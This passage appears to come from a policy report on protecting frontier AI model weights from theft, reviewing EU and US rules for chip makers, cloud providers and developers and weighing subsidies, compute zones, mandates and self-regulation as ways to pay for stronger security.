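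The United States relies mainly on procurement. FedRAMP bases the controls it requires of a cloud provider on how much damage a breach of the government's data would do. That assessment doesn't cover an AI developer's model weights unless they are part of the service the government buys.

The EU may adopt a similar condition. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services used by public bodies. In November, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill proposed extending the scheme to private companies in critical sectors such as energy. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that the requirements would apply only to critical activities, so a provider could keep those separate and run the rest of its cloud as before. UK financial regulators similarly oversee certain technology suppliers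 only for the services that banks and other financial companies depend on, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### Chip makers: secure products and tracked products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the main law covering the security of chips and their firmware. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer has had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* explains that the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. No figures on these reports appear to be public yet.

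From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and, in most cases, provide security updates for at least five years. This should mean fewer old flaws in data centres if cloud providers install the updates. These duties do not require chip makers to add the protection against physical attack that the SL5 Standard calls for. A company that builds accelerators only for its own data centres probably falls outside the law, because it does not put them on the market.

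The United States has no comparable law for commercial chips, and its recent bills focus on where chips go. The Chip Security Act would require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Two related bills would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips and compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

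All three bills moved closer to becoming law on December 3, when the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But Nvidia and the White House got a similar export measure removed from last year's bill.

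Tracking a chip and protecting the data on it are different jobs. A tracker could reveal that a smuggler had moved an accelerator to China, but it would not stop a hacker from copying the model weights stored on an accelerator in Texas. Someone could still smuggle a chip that has flawless firmware. But a tracker is useful only if the chip's owner can't tamper with it, so a chip maker might have to build stronger protection for part of the chip, and could use some of that work to protect customers' data. A badly designed tracker, though, would give attackers another way into the chip.

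Cloud providers have duties of this second kind too. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for certain shipments of chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. A data centre can also need a licence to start serving such customers with chips it already has. The operator has to know who its customers are, but the rule does not set a security standard for it to meet.

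### Federal action on the most capable models

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme to test how well AI models can hack. Security agencies develop a classified test, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they release them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

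The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set and apply the standard without outside review to catch mistakes, and for lacking public criteria for who can be a trusted partner. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the tests while officials keep the final decision, an arrangement similar to the one between FedRAMP and its assessors.

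*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the scheme a de facto licensing system. Developers can formally decline to take part, but the scheme would work like a licence if a developer that declined lost government contracts, or if officials could delay a release by asking for more time. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not use it to check whether either was the case. It was also unclear which models the framework covered.

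Even if the scheme amounts to licensing, it measures how dangerous a model is, not how well its developer guards it. A developer could give the government a month's access, release the model on time, and still have no new duty to protect the weights. The order could still help with security, because a test of hacking ability identifies models whose theft could do a lot of harm to outsiders.

On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The companies included the chip maker Nvidia and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

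Defence contracts are the most likely source of a binding duty to resist attacks by foreign states, though only for developers that do defence work. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to include it in the rules for contractors.

### How a theft could happen without anyone breaking the rules

Suppose that in early 2027 a foreign intelligence agency finds a flaw in an accelerator's firmware that nobody else knows about. It uses the flaw to copy a leading model's weights from a rented data centre in the EU.

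The chip maker has not broken the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act's design rules don't yet apply. Even once they do, they might not help, since they cover known flaws and this one was unknown. The cloud provider may have taken measures proportionate to the risks it knew about. NIS2 also requires it to consider the security of its direct suppliers, but not necessarily of those suppliers' own suppliers. France's bill is stricter, because it makes managers approve measures for the entire supply chain. According to Miller, most businesses check their suppliers with a yearly questionnaire, which would not have revealed a hidden flaw.

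The developer has the strongest duty of the three, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. But the infrastructure belongs to the cloud provider, so the developer can protect it only through its contract with the provider. If the developer signed the code of practice and reasonably set a goal of stopping criminals and insiders, it could argue that its protection was adequate. The Commission might disagree, but it has not yet published a decision on what "adequate" means.

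If the same theft happened at a data centre in Texas, the law would require even less. The chip maker would have no general duty to sell secure firmware, and the cloud provider would have to meet FedRAMP's requirements only for the services it sells to the government. A developer covered by SB 53 would have to show that it had followed its own published plan. It would have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident only if someone died or was injured as a result.

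## Proposals and objections on who should pay

Spies could copy a leading model even if every firm involved followed the rules, so many people want stronger protection, but they disagree about who should pay for it. Most of them are researchers, campaigners or companies with something to gain or lose, and their statements are evidence of what they believe and want rather than of what a policy would achieve.

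### Public money for an option on SL5

Nevo makes the fullest case for public money, starting from two market failures: external harm and competitive pressure. A foreign government could plant a hidden flaw in a model and save it for wartime. The flaw would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to search for it. A developer that spent heavily on security would also fall behind rivals that didn't.

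Nevo finds support for this in the developers' published plans. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. OpenAI promised no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But a company may do more than it promises, and the anonymous account in the Financial Times later placed OpenAI at about SL3.

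Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two or three years. The government would develop the tools for SL5 now without requiring anyone to use them. It could later require their use, reward it or leave the choice to firms. Nevo argues that having this option does not slow AI research.

An option can be worth buying even if it is unlikely to be needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools cost $5 billion and that without them developers would need three years to reach SL5 once a model became dangerous enough to require it. If poor protection during those years would cost society $20 billion a year, the tools are worth buying if the chance of needing them is above about 8%. The tools would also go out of date, so the government would have to keep paying to maintain them.

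Even if a government paid to make the tools available, a developer in a race would still have a reason not to use them, so the government would also need a rule about when developers must use them. Competitive pressure is also as much an argument for a mandate as for a subsidy, because if all domestic developers have to pay, none falls behind the others, though they could still fall behind foreign rivals.

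Nevo wants the government to own the buildings at full-scale SL5 sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and to run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories. Public ownership would stop a company from keeping computing power that taxpayers had bought. However, officials would have to guess years ahead how much capacity developers would need, and developers would have to be willing to move their best models in.

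Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose five tests for policies on automated AI research. One is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared danger never arrives. Nevo's small pilot sites and verification tools would pass that test more easily than full-scale construction. (Fist and Khan work for the Institute for Progress, or IFP, which also published Nevo's essay, so this is not an independent check.)

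The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that Chinese AI is only seven to ten months behind. If so, a theft could give China most of a year's progress, but each secret would lose much of its value within a year. A secure site that takes three years to build would protect only models that do not exist yet.

### Power and permits in return for security

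The government could also offer firms something other than cash. In early 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would commit to protecting strategically important technology. IFP argues that this would make strong security a sensible business decision instead of a handicap.

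IFP's figures suggest that a faster power connection is a much better incentive than cheaper power. A data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity added only about 5% to that, or $560 a year. Halving the price of power would save $280 per chip each year, while a six-month wait for a connection would waste about $5,600 on each chip already bought. Thiergart's suggestion of offering cheaper power to secure firms might not change many decisions.

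The zones would cost taxpayers less than building secure sites outright, and IFP designed the plan around steps the president could take without a new law. But the plan would place some of the burden on neighbours. They would have less say because some projects would be exempt from environmental review, and they would face more pollution because the zones would rely heavily on natural gas at first.

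The government would also lose bargaining power once the company had its permits and power plant. A lease on federal land could solve this if it let the government evict a tenant that broke its security promises.

The zones are meant for training, and IFP expects companies to serve finished models from data centres closer to customers. A thief could copy the weights from one of those data centres instead, so the security commitment would have to cover every site that holds the weights, including sites that got no help with power. IFP also says companies lack the expertise to stop the best attackers, and faster permits would not provide it.

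### Rules that firms pay to meet

Mitch and colleagues at RAND rated four ways to strengthen developers' security. They relied on case studies, interviews and other research, since nobody has tried any of the options on AI developers.

| Option | Security gained | Likely compliance | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
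| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and sort developers into tiers by how much computation they used in training. All developers would follow basic rules, perhaps at about SL3. Those with the riskiest models would also have to stop sophisticated state attackers, by whatever methods they chose. Officials would inspect the sites and try to break in. They could fine developers, publicise their failures or suspend their operations.

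This option covers every high-risk developer, so it deals directly with competitive pressure. The main objection is the burden, which Mitch and colleagues expect to be heavy. Computation is also a rough guide to danger, since a small model could be very good at hacking.

The procurement option costs firms less but leaves an important security gap. Federal agencies can already use some leading models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues note that the developers do not have to apply all the same controls to the systems on which they build those models. A spy could steal the copy in the developer's own offices instead of the protected one.

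An industry body would understand the technology best, but would have trouble punishing its members. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards relied on government-authorised powers. AI companies have no equivalent powers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November document with no named author, proposes sorting models by danger instead of computation. Government agencies would publish a hazard scale and the safeguards each level requires within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, to check protection against theft and misuse. Companies that hid serious risks in AI for high-risk military or intelligence work could face civil liability.

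Six months looks optimistic, because the government had not produced its standards for high-security data centres 11 months after the AI Action Plan called for them. The framework also has no budget and does not specify who would pay the examiners. Their salaries would be a minor problem. If six developers each had 20 examiners paid a hypothetical $300,000 a year, the total would be $36 million a year, which the government could recover from the developers in fees. The safeguards would cost far more, and companies would presumably pay for them.

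The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to hire an independent verifier licensed by the government, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. This would deter far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may look for a lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to revoke verifiers' licences.

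Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests a simpler rule that would require companies to prevent the theft of weights before they train more powerful models. A developer that stayed insecure would have to delay training, which may hurt it more than a fine when it is racing competitors. Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing weights, although no such theft has become public.

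Any of these laws would probably need the support of both parties, because President Trump opposes binding rules and the Senate needs 67 votes to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January. At least 11 Republicans would therefore have to join them. Wiblin thinks some popular measures, possibly including protection for weights, could win that many.

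### Leaving security to the firms

The strongest argument for leaving security to developers is that they have a lot to lose. Mitch and colleagues note that developers already have commercial reasons to protect their secrets and reputations, that several have published security plans, and that many have the money and skill to carry them out. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

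There is some evidence that a developer will accept a cost to improve security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. By Epoch AI's estimate, a one-gigawatt data centre left idle for six weeks would waste about $1 billion. The delay probably cost Anthropic less than that in computing, because the company could have used its chips for other work, but it may also have let rivals catch up.

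However, this is the company's own account, and Anthropic was expected to go public around that time, which gave it an extra reason to look careful. Amodei also wants laws that would make competitors take similar steps, so he evidently doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading developers who described a lax attitude to safety and security.

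Foreign spies may target the people who run a company, and its own security staff may find it awkward to investigate them.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of leading AI developers as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Even if they are right, companies could still pay. For example, the government sets security rules for nuclear power plants, and the operators have to meet them.

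A better argument against strict rules is that they could protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose a security programme costs $100 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $50 billion. Exempting small companies would avoid this problem but could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. A subsidy makes sense in this case, because a smaller developer with a dangerous model may be unable to afford the protection that everyone else needs it to have.

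### What developers have asked for

By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). These documents are also a form of lobbying. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week, according to a commentary with the same title (Khan, 2026).

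Anthropic has drafted a bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. On Baker Botts' account, the duties do not include a set level of protection against theft. The bill would also override some state laws.

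Amodei's later, stricter outline includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, safety thresholds they must meet before going further, and evaluators with almost the same access as employees. A company that already does many of these things would gain if its rivals had to do them too. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the proposal, but so would any careful firm in the two-firm game at $260 million, where a rule binding both firms helps both.

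A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants the government to choose the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for mandatory audits and binding rules, and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. Anthropic also supports outside evaluation but disagrees with the coalition about state laws.

None of these requests, as described, is for a security grant. The help discussed in Mitch and colleagues' interviews with officials, developers and security experts was also mostly in kind. It included things a rich company cannot simply buy, such as intelligence, technical standards, break-in tests by government teams and access to official staff vetting.

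OpenAI once raised the idea of public financial backing, though for computing capacity, not security. In November 2025, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for AI infrastructure cheaper. After criticism, she said the company was not seeking one, and Altman said it did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

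A government loan guarantee could fund security at no cost to taxpayers if the company repaid its loans. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points, the company would save $200 million a year, which the government could require it to spend on security. But if demand for AI fell and the company could not repay, taxpayers might owe billions for a data centre that no longer held anything worth protecting.

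### Whether rich companies need public money

The most obvious objection to subsidies is that the largest companies can afford to protect themselves. IFP reported that Microsoft was on track to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and that OpenAI and SoftBank planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. If stronger security added 5% to the cost of the $500 billion plan, that would be $25 billion. But these figures are planned spending, not profits, and companies may have to borrow much of the money.

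A company that can afford a safeguard may still choose not to buy it. The developer in the earlier example would decline the $20 million safeguard however rich it was, because the safeguard would save it only $10 million. The companies' wealth is therefore a good reason to choose a mandate over a subsidy, but not a reason to leave security to them.

A reasonable argument for helping even rich companies is that defending the country against foreign governments is normally the state's job. A shop pays for its own locks but not for air defence. By that reasoning, developers should pay to keep out criminals and dishonest employees (SL3), and taxpayers should pay part of the cost of keeping out the most capable states (SL5). But a company that chooses to build something a foreign army would want to steal creates some of the danger itself and keeps the profits.

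The second objection to subsidies is that public money may replace private money. Suppose a developer plans to spend $300 million on security, receives a $200 million grant, and cuts its own spending to $150 million. Total spending rises by only $50 million, so each extra dollar of security costs taxpayers four dollars. Many of the hospitals that received an incentive to adopt encryption may have adopted it anyway.

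A mandate could limit this problem. If the law required the developer to meet SL3 at its own expense and the government helped pay only for measures beyond it, the developer could not use the grant to pay for basic protection. The developer might have bought some of the more advanced measures without the grant, but officials could reduce that waste by funding only measures with little commercial value, such as shielding against radio signals.

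### Control that comes with support

A company that accepts public money may have to accept more control by officials, who could then use that control for political or commercial ends. Recent events give grounds for concern. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. In August, ARI said that the administration was regularly blocking the release of advanced models under unspecified criteria. However, the president's June executive order expressly bars interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

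In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will inevitably tighten their control of AI because the dangers to national security are real. He worries that power over the technology will end up with intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees, and he wants security measures that distribute some of that power more widely.

Developers had mostly received services from the government, not cash, so officials evidently did not need subsidies to gain influence over them, and refusing public money would give a company little protection from control. The type of support still affects what power officials gain. A grant for a shielded room gives them something to inspect, and official vetting gives them a say in whom the company may employ. In a government-owned data centre like the one Nevo proposes, officials could lock a developer out of its own model.

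Clear limits on officials' powers would help. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to block, and this standard may be too high to cover a developer that merely guards its weights badly. But judges could also review decisions to withdraw security funding or refuse a clearance under a lower standard.

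### Suppliers abroad

Much of the AI compute supply chain is outside the United States, so American taxpayers could pay for excellent protection at home and still depend on a foreign factory. The factory's host government has reason to protect local jobs and tax revenue, but much of the harm from a tampered chip would fall on other countries.

Suppose better protection at a foreign chip maker would cost $250 million and save the company $100 million. It would also prevent $50 million of harm in the company's home country, $120 million in the United States and $60 million in Europe. The work is worth doing, but the company would lose $150 million by paying for it alone, and no single government would gain enough to cover that loss. If the three governments shared the $150 million in proportion to their gains, the United States would pay about $78 million, Europe $39 million and the home country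 $33 million. Each government would also be tempted to free ride by understating its gains and letting the others pay.

Buyers could pay instead, through higher prices. A government can cause this by setting security standards for imports, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does. The foreign company then pays first and recovers the cost from its customers. Import standards work poorly when only a few companies can make the product. A country that banned the leading chips because of weak factory security would hurt its own cloud providers and developers, so the chip maker has reason to doubt that it would impose a ban.

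Production could also be moved home. IFP argues that American intelligence agencies can protect data centres better on American soil, and Nevo suggests considering domestic production of the most critical parts and a reserve of them, like the national oil reserve. A reserve would help if an attack stopped production, but not much if the stored parts had the same hidden flaw as the parts they replaced. Building a factory also costs far more than improving security at an existing one.

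The United States already finances AI projects abroad. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* recommends adding new security guarantees to two programmes, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica. The institute's main aims are jobs and competition with China, so it might not want conditions strict enough to drive customers away.

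U.S. government loans or grants to a foreign supplier could pay for better protection if the contract allowed inspections. But the supplier's government may not let American officials examine a factory that it considers vital to its security. It might offer to do the inspections instead, and the United States would then have to trust its report.
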